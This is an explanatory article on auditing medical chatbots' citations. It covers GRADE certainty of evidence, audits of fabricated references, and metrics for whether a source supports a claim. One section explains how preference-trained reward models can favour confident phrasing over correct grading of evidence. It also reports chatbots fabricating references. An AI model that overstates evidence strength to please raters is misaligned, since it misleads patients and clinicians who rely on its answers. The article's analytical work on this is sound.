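# Checking whether cited studies support the strength of evidence that medical chatbots claim

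## What a medical chatbot claims when it cites evidence

A medical chatbot is a language model that answers health questions for patients or clinicians. Many of these systems attach references to published research, and some also say how good that research is. One of them might write: "Strong evidence shows that vitamin D supplements prevent cancer," with two papers cited at the end of the sentence. Anyone who wants to check that sentence has four claims to check:

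1. Both papers exist. A language model can produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a publication that nobody ever wrote.
2. Both papers support the statement. A paper reporting that people with little vitamin D in their blood get more cancer does not support a claim about supplements.
3. Both papers report good studies. A randomized trial, in which chance decides who takes the supplement, carries more weight than a doctor's report of a single patient.
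4. The whole body of research on the question deserves the word "strong", and that includes every trial the chatbot left out.

The last claim is easy to overlook. A chatbot may describe two real, well-run trials accurately and still be wrong to call the evidence "strong", because five other trials found no effect. Reading the two papers more carefully would not reveal this. Audits of chatbots mostly count claim-source pairs, each consisting of one factual statement and one source cited for it (the vitamin D sentence yields two). These pairs cannot include trials that the chatbot didn't cite.

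Peng and Feng (2026) make similar distinctions in a conceptual article, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, but have not tested them empirically. They ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. Their notion of adequacy covers study design, population and how current the source is, but it is still a property of the cited source.

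Commercial products already blur the difference between whether a source supports an answer and how strong the evidence is. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) names OpenEvidence, System, Consensus, SciSummary and Perplexity among the services that connect a language model to the biomedical literature. It describes System and Perplexity as using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the literature and the model then writes its answer from the text returned. Baldwin and colleagues, who work at Atropos Health, propose a coloured badge for such answers. An answer gets a green badge when the retrieved text is related to the question and directly answers it, and when the answer adds nothing to that text. They call green answers high-confidence and associate them with well-established evidence, but none of their criteria covers the design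 or number of studies. A green badge therefore shows that the text supports the answer, but not how strong the evidence is. One of the libraries they compare is Atropos Health's own collection of observational studies, which most guideline bodies would initially rate as low-certainty evidence.

### Certainty of evidence

"Strong" describes the certainty of evidence, the technical term for how confident one can be that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate from all relevant studies. Most guideline bodies rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Over 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane systematic review authors.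 The GRADE handbook uses "strength of evidence", "quality of evidence" and "certainty in evidence" interchangeably. So it seems fair, if a little strict, to read a chatbot's "strong evidence" as a claim that the evidence meets GRADE's top level.

GRADE has four levels of certainty in evidence. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains each in plain words, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) matches each to a way of stating the result.

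| GRADE level | Meaning | How to state a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | A lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The true effect might differ markedly from the estimate | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs markedly from the estimate | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

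The last column matters for chatbots because it gives ordinary hedging words a fixed meaning. Under this scheme, a chatbot that writes "vitamin D prevents cancer" implies high certainty even if it never uses the word "strong".

Reviewers start evidence from randomized trials at high and evidence from non-randomized studies at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. (Reviewers who use a newer bias tool called ROBINS-I may start both at high, but they should generally then lower the non-randomized evidence by two levels.) Five things can lower the rating: risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies covered different patients or outcomes from those in question), imprecision, and publication bias (negative results go unpublished). A serious problem lowers it by one level and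 a very serious one by two. Three things can raise the rating, mostly for non-randomized studies: a large effect, a larger effect at larger doses, and biases that would have worked against the observed result.

Each rating applies to a single outcome. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with compression stockings on long flights. For blood clots without symptoms, nine studies with 2,637 participants suggest that stockings cut the risk from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk travellers to 1 per 1,000, and the certainty is high. For clots in the superficial veins, the certainty is moderate because the confidence interval includes no difference. For swelling, it is low. The effect on swelling appears very large, at 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but nobody had validated the measurement, and the people who made it knew who wore the stockings. "Strong evidence shows that stockings help on flights"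 therefore has no single grade. The vitamin D sentence also has no single grade until someone decides whether "prevent cancer" means fewer diagnoses or fewer deaths.

The strength of evidence also depends on the size of effect the speaker has in mind. Guyatt and colleagues treat certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. In their example, a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the question is whether the drugs reduce deaths at all, the whole interval shows a benefit, and reviewers don't lower the rating for imprecision. If the question is whether the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval crosses that threshold and the rating drops one level. With a threshold of 5 deaths, the rating doesn't drop. Two competent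 graders can therefore disagree about whether the same data are "strong" simply because they are asking different questions.

### Study design, recommendations and truth

Evidence level is one of three other things often mistaken for certainty. It ranks a single study by its design, with randomized trials near the top and case reports near the bottom. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes a well-known scale of this kind. A review of guideline writing in paediatric surgery, *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, contrasts the Oxford scale with GRADE, which rates the evidence for an outcome across studies and has explicit criteria for raising or lowering the rating. A chatbot that calls the evidence strong because the source is a randomized trial has confused level with certainty, since the trial may be small, unblinded and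 the only one of its kind.

The strength of a recommendation is different from the certainty of the evidence behind it. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) defines strength as the extent to which one can be confident that an intervention's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), guideline panels should in general make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. High certainty is not enough by itself, because excellent evidence of a tiny benefit gives little reason for a strong recommendation.

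The letters of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues recommendations on screening and other preventive services for people without symptoms, show the difference well. In the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Grade Definitions*, certainty is the likelihood that the panel has correctly assessed a service's net benefit, meaning benefit minus harm. The panel then combines that certainty with the size of the net benefit. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force sets out the combinations in a grid, in which "I" stands for insufficient evidence:

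| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

A D grade is a recommendation against a service, and the evidence behind it can be as good as the evidence behind an A. A D can rest on high certainty that the service does not help or does more harm than good.

The letter grade also doesn't always show how certain the panel is. An A implies high certainty and an I implies low, but B, C and D can each mean either high or moderate. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* lists the grades for colorectal cancer screening: B at ages 45 to 49, A from 50 to 75, and C above 75. The C establishes only that the panel has at least moderate certainty of a small net benefit, not that the research is worse for people over 75.

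Certainty also differs from truth. High certainty is a reason to expect a claim to hold up, but the claim can still be false, and one with very little evidence can turn out to be right. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, builds a dataset around this distinction, labeling clinical claims for the strength of their evidence and, separately, as true, false or uncertain. A chatbot can therefore give the correct conclusion while misstating the strength of the evidence, and ordinary accuracy tests would miss the error.

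### How training could reward one or the other

Whether a chatbot learns to state the strength of evidence correctly depends partly on what its developers reward. To decide what to reward, developers most often rely on preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same question a rater thought was better, but not why. If one answer to the vitamin D question says "strong evidence" and the other says "a few trials suggest", and the rater picks the first, the label is the same whether the rater checked the trials or just liked the tone.

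Collecting a label for every answer a model might write is out of the question, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It assigns each answer a number r, and a common formula turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted preference:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters prefer either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' labels as closely as possible. Whatever raters tend to favour therefore earns a higher score. This applies to confident phrases as well as correct ones, unless the raters' checks distinguish between them.

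In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The score can also come from another source, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. An evidence-grading reward would similarly reward the chatbot for stating the strength of the evidence correctly, whatever the conclusion.

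### Why not simply reward the accepted answer

The obvious alternative, rewarding a model for agreeing with current medical consensus, would teach it some unsound practices along with the sound ones, because later trials sometimes overturn established practices. This approach does take raters less work, since they need only the relevant guideline, and on most questions the guideline is probably the best answer available.

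Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) tried to count such cases in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They define a reversal as a practice that a randomized trial finds no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. They went through 3,017 articles on randomized trials in JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, found 415 candidates, and dropped 19 after a search for systematic reviews that refuted them. The remaining 396 make up 13 percent of the articles. New practices were the subject of 1,373 articles, and the reversals are about 24 percent of the other 1,644, which tested practices already in use. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, about 13 percent.

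These reversals don't show that a quarter of medicine is wrong, because researchers presumably test an established practice when somebody already doubts it, and leading journals tend to publish surprising results. Some of the reversals are also not final. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109, and there was no review for the other 78. The catalogue includes annual mammography from age 40 because of a trial that found a relative risk of breast cancer death of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. That interval is compatible with a one-third reduction in deaths, so the trial failed to demonstrate a benefit but didn't show that there is none.

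The argument about rewards depends on how good the evidence was before the reversal. National stroke guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent clots after a stroke, although Herrera-Perez and colleagues note a lack of trials in patients who had just had one. A 2009 trial then compared 1,265 patients who wore the stockings with 1,262 who did not. Clots occurred in 10 percent of those who wore them and 10.5 percent of those who did not, and adverse events in 5 percent and 1 percent respectively. Before that trial, a reward for consensus would have favoured "use the stockings", whereas a reward for correct grading would have favoured something like "guidelines recommend them, but there is little trial evidence in stroke patients", which would still have been a fair account of the earlier evidence after the trial.

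Grading would not help with the reversal of a practice that really did have strong evidence behind it. It is unclear from the catalogue how common such reversals are. Tayebi Arasteh uses 395 reversals from it as examples of strongly supported claims that proved false, and assigns nearly all of them a high grade for the period before the reversal. The stockings fit that description badly, and so does mammography for women in their forties, since the catalogue says nobody had established its benefit. If many of the others are like these two, the catalogue mostly records cases where confidence exceeded the evidence, which is the failure that an evidence-grading reward targets.

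A grade has an advantage over a bare conclusion because it also indicates how likely the conclusion is to change. Under the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's definitions, future studies are unlikely to have much effect on a high-certainty conclusion, but new information could change a moderate-certainty one. Over enough claims, later trials should therefore overturn high-graded conclusions less often than others, and if they don't, something is wrong with the grading.

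Rewarding a chatbot for grading evidence correctly requires a correct grade to compare with. This can come from a rater who works it out or from a reference grade, meaning one that a review or guideline body has already published. Working it out is slow because, as Schünemann and colleagues recommend, two people should ideally assess the evidence independently and then agree on every reason for lowering the rating. Using published grades is quicker, but converting them to a common scale can introduce errors. To put several sources on one four-level scale, Tayebi Arasteh converts the Task Force's A to high, B to moderate, C to low, and both D and I to very low. But the Task Force can give a D when it is highly certain that a service does not help. This error can hardly affect the pooled results, since the Task Force supplies only 122 of the 20,611 graded claims. If the same conversion were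 used as a training signal, though, it would reward a chatbot for calling the evidence very weak in those cases.

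## Checking that the cited paper exists

A reference to a medical paper normally gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often an identifier as well. The two common identifiers are the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code registered by the publisher, and the PubMed number or PMID, which belongs to the paper's record in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research. Anyone can check whether the paper exists without access to its full text:

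1. Look up the identifier, at doi.org for a DOI or in PubMed for a PMID, and see which paper comes up.
2. Search for the title in PubMed, then in CrossRef (a registry of DOIs), then in Google Scholar, which also covers theses, preprints and conference papers.
3. Compare the authors, journal and year with the record.
4. Classify the reference as correct, real with errors, or fabricated.

The remaining steps are needed even if the first one turns up a paper, because it may be the wrong paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes thousands of suspected fabrications in published articles that pair a plausible but nonexistent title with an identifier for an unrelated paper. A missing identifier is a weak warning sign. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found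 that 54 percent of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26 percent of the rest. One of their three models, DeepSeek-V3, attached an identifier to every reference it made up.

A failed search doesn't prove that a paper doesn't exist, since the paper may be in a source that the databases don't index. Lookups can also fail for technical reasons, and *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models in orthodontics, counts these failures separately from references that no database returned. When its authors rechecked 143 DOIs by hand, they recorded one as absent only if both CrossRef and the DOI resolver gave a definite "not found". The choice of databases also depends on the language of the literature. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*,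 questioned the models in Chinese and added the Chinese database CNKI as a last place to search.

Software can do much of this work, but it makes mistakes. The organizers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on submissions and reported a significant false-positive rate, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers. A false positive here is a real paper flagged as fabricated, so a person should check each flagged reference before anyone acts on it.

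### Wrong details and invented papers

A cited paper may be real even if its PubMed number (PMID) is wrong. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 for the research behind orthopaedic guidelines and found PMIDs that were off by one digit or belonged to another article in the same journal. If the title and authors are right, the reader can still find the paper with a quick search, but no search will find a fabricated paper.

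Counting references with errors as fabrications greatly raises the reported rate. Bernstein and colleagues checked 2,736 references and counted 195 (7.13 percent) as fabrications, but 1,020 had a wrong PMID. If they had counted every wrong PMID as a fabrication, the rate would have been at least 37 percent. Only 1,350 references (49.34 percent) had no errors, so someone who calls every imperfect reference a "hallucination" could report 51 percent from the same data.

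Some errors are hard to classify. ChatGPT-5, for example, sometimes blended the titles of two similar studies into a title that no paper has. A sensible rule is to ask whether the title, authors and year together still identify one particular paper. Seifi and Seyfi's scale includes intermediate cases: 0 for an accurate reference, 1 for a minor slip such as a typo or wrong page, 2 for a wrong title, author, journal or year, and 3 for a complete fabrication. In their data, GPT-5.3's error rate is 69 percent if every score above 0 counts, 44 percent if only 2 and 3 count, and 27 percent if only complete fabrications count.

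Auditors also define "hallucinated" and "fabricated" references differently. Bernstein and colleagues count studies that PubMed does not index as hallucinated, so some of their 195 hallucinated references may exist. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, count irrelevant sources as hallucinations along with nonexistent ones. Kang and colleagues code every article they could not retrieve as fabricated.

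The fabrication rate also depends on which citations are counted. Kang and colleagues report that 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations (33 percent) were fabricated. But 20 of the 39 were general mentions of a guideline, without enough detail to look up. Of the 19 citations of a specific source, 13 (68 percent) were fabricated. Gemini-2.5-Pro had no fabrications in the same audit, but 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of this kind. A model can also avoid fabrication by giving no references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific reference for 70 percent of the questions. An audit should therefore report missing and unspecific references separately, alongside the fabrication rate.

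### What the audits found

In February and March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues ran the largest of the recent audits of a general-purpose chatbot. They turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 from their own accounts. The chatbot could search the web, but nobody recorded when it did. Each student checked only the references in their own 70 answers, so the study could not measure how often graders would agree. Only 28 of the 350 answers had entirely correct references.

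On March 10, 2026, Seifi and Seyfi switched off search in GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and asked each for ten papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Two specialists scored all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 95 percent, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The fabrications clustered by topic. Grok fabricated none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine of ten on a complication of bleeding around the brain. Overall, Grok fabricated 50 percent of its references and GPT 27 percent, but after accounting for the clustering, Seifi and Seyfi could not rule out that the two models fabricate equally often.

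Sidhu and colleagues tested nine chatbots on August 20, 2025, with six questions that patients might ask about surgery, such as the risks of gallbladder removal. They asked each question once as written and once with "Please provide references" added, and collected 1,249 references. Five models had no hallucinated references. Grok 3 had the highest rate at 34 percent, but that was only about ten of its roughly 29 references.

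The April 2025 audit by Kang and colleagues used questions that parents had selected about hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis that surgeons usually repair in early childhood. Two reviewers sorted the citations of five free chatbots into five categories. Their kappa was 0.702 before they discussed their disagreements, noticeably lower than Seifi and Seyfi's. This is probably partly because the reviewers had to decide when a reference was only partly verifiable and when a guideline mention was too vague to count.

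OpenEvidence, the medical search product, did best in that audit and also did well in a much larger test. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

| Audit | System and setting | References | Fabricated | Any error, fabrications included |
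|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | 2,736 | 7% | 51% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, search off | 100 | 27% | 69% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4, search off | 100 | 50% | 73% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3, search off | 100 | 8% | 23% |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Grok 3, default settings | about 29 | 34%, including irrelevant sources | not reported |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Grok 4, default settings | about 180 | 0% | not reported |
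| Kang and colleagues | DeepSeek, free version | 39 | 33% | not comparable |
| Kang and colleagues | OpenEvidence, free version | 47 | 0% | 0% |
| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 4,979 | none confirmed | three attribution errors |

A well-publicized audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in BMJ Open in 2026, does not fit in this table. In February 2025, they tested five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they designed the prompts to push the models toward misinformation and also asked for scientific references. Pharmacy Business' *Chatbots provide inaccurate, incomplete medical information* gives an average score of 40 percent for the completeness of the references and adds that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A completeness score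 is not a fabrication rate, so this one does not mean that 60 percent of the references were fabricated. The prompts may also have made the references worse, because a chatbot asked for research behind a false claim may have no real paper to cite.

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the spread probably comes from whether the system retrieves documents or writes references from memory. A language model without search writes a reference like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It may therefore combine a real surgeon's name, a suitable journal and a plausible year that don't belong to the same paper. A system with search can copy the details from a record it has retrieved.

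The surgical audit fits this explanation. Four of its nine chatbots gave references only when Sidhu and colleagues asked for them, and all four hallucinated some. The other five gave references without being asked and hallucinated none. Sidhu and colleagues did not record which systems had searched, but one would expect a system that searches to cite sources unasked. Grok 4 fabricated none of its roughly 180 references in the surgical audit, but 50 of 100 when Seifi and Seyfi turned retrieval off. The two tests also differ in subject and in the kind of source needed, since a hospital web page can answer a patient's question about appendicitis, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

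Chatbots still fabricate some references when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they cited. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every tool except OpenEvidence returned some hallucinated citations. ChatGPT-5's 7 percent in the orthopaedic audit may well be an average over answers with and without search, since half or more of the answers contained no fabricated reference and the worst contained seven.

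The prompt matters too, especially the number of references it asks for. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* describes a cardiology test in which lists of up to ten references contained no fabricated citations. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 produced ten fabrications (17 percent), all after the 11th reference. Nine of the ten concerned a new and broad topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. A fixed quota seems to encourage the model to fill the remaining places with invented references. Seifi and Seyfi asked for exactly ten papers, all from 2020 or later, and told the models not to fabricate, but evidently they still did. Subject matter probably has an effect as well. Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that ChatGPT-5 cited well-established studies with distinctive titles more accurately than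 others.

Newer models may be better on the whole, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2024 test on references for medical systematic reviews, with rates from 28.6 percent for GPT-4 to 91.4 percent for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Most recent figures are lower, but the tests are different. An earlier orthopaedic audit of ChatGPT-4o mini found 7.9 percent, close to ChatGPT-5's 7.13 percent, and Bernstein and colleagues explicitly warn against treating the difference as progress. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest fabrication rate of Seifi and Seyfi's three models although it was probably the oldest. (PsyPost dates it to December 2024.)

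Small audits of other recent models had similar results. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, 11 of 45 references fully matched PubMed, 19 existed but had clear errors, and the researchers could not verify the remaining 15 as PubMed articles. The rosacea comparison gives ranges of 18.2 to 50 percent for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10 to 58.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The broadest comparison, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked each model for references to accompany passages of biomedical text and distinguished between invented references, refusals and real papers with wrong details.

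For these reasons, it is risky to apply a fabrication rate measured in one setting to another. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, begins by noting that nobody can reliably predict which models, subjects or prompts will produce more fabricated references. Audits also take a long time to appear. Kang and colleagues collected their answers in April 2025 and published in July 2026, and Tiller and colleagues' test included a 2022 version of ChatGPT. Anyone who needs the rate for a particular chatbot should check a sample of its current references, using the same search setting as its users.

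### Fabricated references inside real papers

A checker will also meet these references outside chatbot answers. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched for them in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed number.

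For each of the 97.1 million references, software written by Topaz and colleagues fetched the record behind the identifier and compared it with the details given in the reference. It then set aside mismatches caused by formatting, partly with the help of a language model, and searched for the rest in PubMed, CrossRef, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. If none of them had the paper, Topaz and colleagues classed the reference as fabricated. If the paper existed but the identifier was wrong, they classed it as a reference error. One of their examples, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", does not match any paper exactly but is probably a careless abbreviation of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities.

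Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, roughly when one would expect papers written with chatbots to start appearing in journals. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing.

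The count of fabricated references could be too high or too low. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them and found a precision of 91 percent, so around one in eleven flagged references may not be fabricated. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications the software missed, and they excluded the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed number. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks considerable detail about the method (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

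A reference in a published paper is still far more likely to be real than one from a chatbot without search. The audit's figures work out to about one fabricated reference in 24,000. But a checker can go wrong by relying on a paper's reference list instead of looking up the study. Suppose a chatbot cites a real review to show that vitamin D prevents cancer, and the review attributes this finding to a trial. The checker can confirm that the review exists and makes the claim, but the trial could still be fictitious. Fabricated references are also most common in review articles, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types.

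Fabricated references are also concentrated in certain papers. CIDRAP's summary lists 246 papers with at least three. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were made up. The fake references named real urologists as authors and had titles that fitted the paper's narrow subject. A checker who finds one fabricated reference has good reason to look up every other reference in the same paper that matters to the claim.

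Several papers can cite the same reference even if it doesn't exist. Topaz says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it, so an entry without a link to a publisher, library or database record is weak evidence that the work exists. A checker also can't rely on a correction notice to reveal a fake reference, since publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did the audit.

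### A real paper can still be the wrong one

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet analysis was "low-hanging fruit". He considers AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem and harder to detect. Looking up a paper's title doesn't show whether the paper contains the claim it is cited for.

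Lotan and colleagues say they checked whether OpenEvidence's references existed and what kind they were, but not whether they supported the product's clinical claims. Their result is good evidence that OpenEvidence rarely or never cites papers that don't exist, but it doesn't show how often OpenEvidence misrepresents the papers it cites. Bernstein and colleagues likewise describe their figure of 49.34 percent error-free references as an upper bound on reliability, because a perfectly formatted reference can be irrelevant to the recommendation.

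In the hypospadias audit, all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real, yet eight clinicians who reviewed the chatbots' answers for patient safety gave it five of the nine "severe" flags, more than any other chatbot. It wrongly recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for distal hypospadias, the form in which the opening lies nearest the tip of the penis. Kang and colleagues did not check whether the cited papers recommended this, so the advice may have come from a poor source or from a misreading of a good one. To find out which, a person or an automated checker such as SourceCheckup has to compare the claim with the text of the papers.

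## Checking that the paper supports the claim

To find out whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, a checker splits the answer into single statements and pairs each with its citations. The checker then looks in each source for the relevant passage and labels the pair as supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. The table gives an example of each label. The first two come from *MedCite* by Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), who built a system that adds citations to medical answers. The last two come from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which describes mistakes by GPT-4 with web search.

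| Label | Statement in the answer | Content of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | In a bladder cancer trial, the drug avelumab prolonged survival compared with supportive care alone | A report from the same trial gives this result |
| Partly supported | Fruits like apples are a rich source of vitamin C | Oranges, strawberries and kiwis are excellent sources, with no mention of apples |
| Unsupported | The starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator is 360 joules | Only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions |
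| Contradicted | The criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups | The findings do not support the assumption that each criterion has equal impact |

The right label can be hard to choose. Stanford HAI treats the gambling example as a contradiction, but criteria could differ in impact and still apply equally to everyone. A rater who saw only the quoted finding might therefore reasonably choose "unsupported". Other pairs require medical knowledge. For example, Wang and colleagues mention the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A source can support this claim by reporting raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

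A checker can also miss the relevant passage and judge a supported statement to be unsupported. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe an automated checker for answers about cancer. They split treatment guidelines into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and their software retrieved the seven pieces closest in meaning to each statement. This worked better than reusing the pieces retrieved for the original question. They also let the checker treat the user's question as a source, because guidelines can't confirm details about a particular patient.

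### Choices that change the result

The same answer can score higher or lower depending on how finely the checker splits it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the preprint that introduced the automated checker SourceCheckup. The preprint gives the example of a sentence stating that 28.4 percent of men and 1.2 percent of women with two copies of a certain gene variant have disease from iron overload. SourceCheckup splits this into one statement about men and one about women. If the source gave only the figure for men, the sentence would score 50 percent after the split and zero without it.

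Splitting an answer into small statements also adds statements that are easy to support. An answer about whether avelumab works for bladder cancer may begin by explaining what avelumab is, and almost any paper on the drug supports that explanation. This raises the share of supported statements without improving the citations for the actual answer. Counting only the answers in which every statement is supported puts long answers at a disadvantage, because they contain more statements that could lack support. In the preprint, GPT-4 with web search averaged 6.2 statements per response and Gemini Pro averaged 2.6.

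Some models put a footnote after each statement, while others list their links at the end of a paragraph. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to tell which source belonged to which statement, so SourceCheckup compares every statement with every source in the response and accepts the statement if any source supports it. This is lenient, because a statement can pass even if its own footnote leads to the wrong paper.

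A checker can also read all the sources for a statement together. A statement whose two halves are supported by different sources would then pass, though it would fail if checked against each source separately. But combining sources can also let through a conclusion that none of them reaches. For example, one trial might show that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another study might find fewer strokes in people with lower blood pressure. Together they seem to support the claim that the drug prevents strokes, which neither study tested.

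Partial support is common, so how it is scored matters. Wang and colleagues cite a medical fact-checking study in which the evidence partly supported 62.4 percent of the claims.

### Citation recall and precision

Wang and colleagues score partial support differently in each of their two metrics. A judge, who can be a person or a model, first gives a statement s and a source c a score, Attr(s, c). The score is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for anything else, including contradiction. Citation recall then measures whether all the sources together support the whole statement, and citation precision measures whether each source supports at least part of it:

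Recall(s) = 1 if Attr(s, c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Precision(cᵢ) = 1 if Attr(s, cᵢ) > 0, and 0 otherwise

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. F₁ combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The apple statement comes from the instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their raters, and has two citations. Article 1 lists oranges, strawberries and kiwis as excellent sources of vitamin C. Article 2 discusses the fibre in apples and doesn't mention vitamin C. Suppose a second statement completes the answer, "Oranges and kiwis are rich in vitamin C", and cites only Article 1.

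| Statement | Citation | Attr for this citation | Precision | Recall of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples are rich in vitamin C | Article 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| | Article 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Oranges and kiwis are rich in vitamin C | Article 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the two statements has full support, so recall is 50 percent. Two of the three citations contribute something, so precision is 67 percent, and F₁ is 57 percent. Giving half a point for partial support would raise recall to 75 percent, and counting only citations that provide full support would lower precision to 33 percent. A single number for "citation accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret if the audit doesn't explain how it scored partial support.

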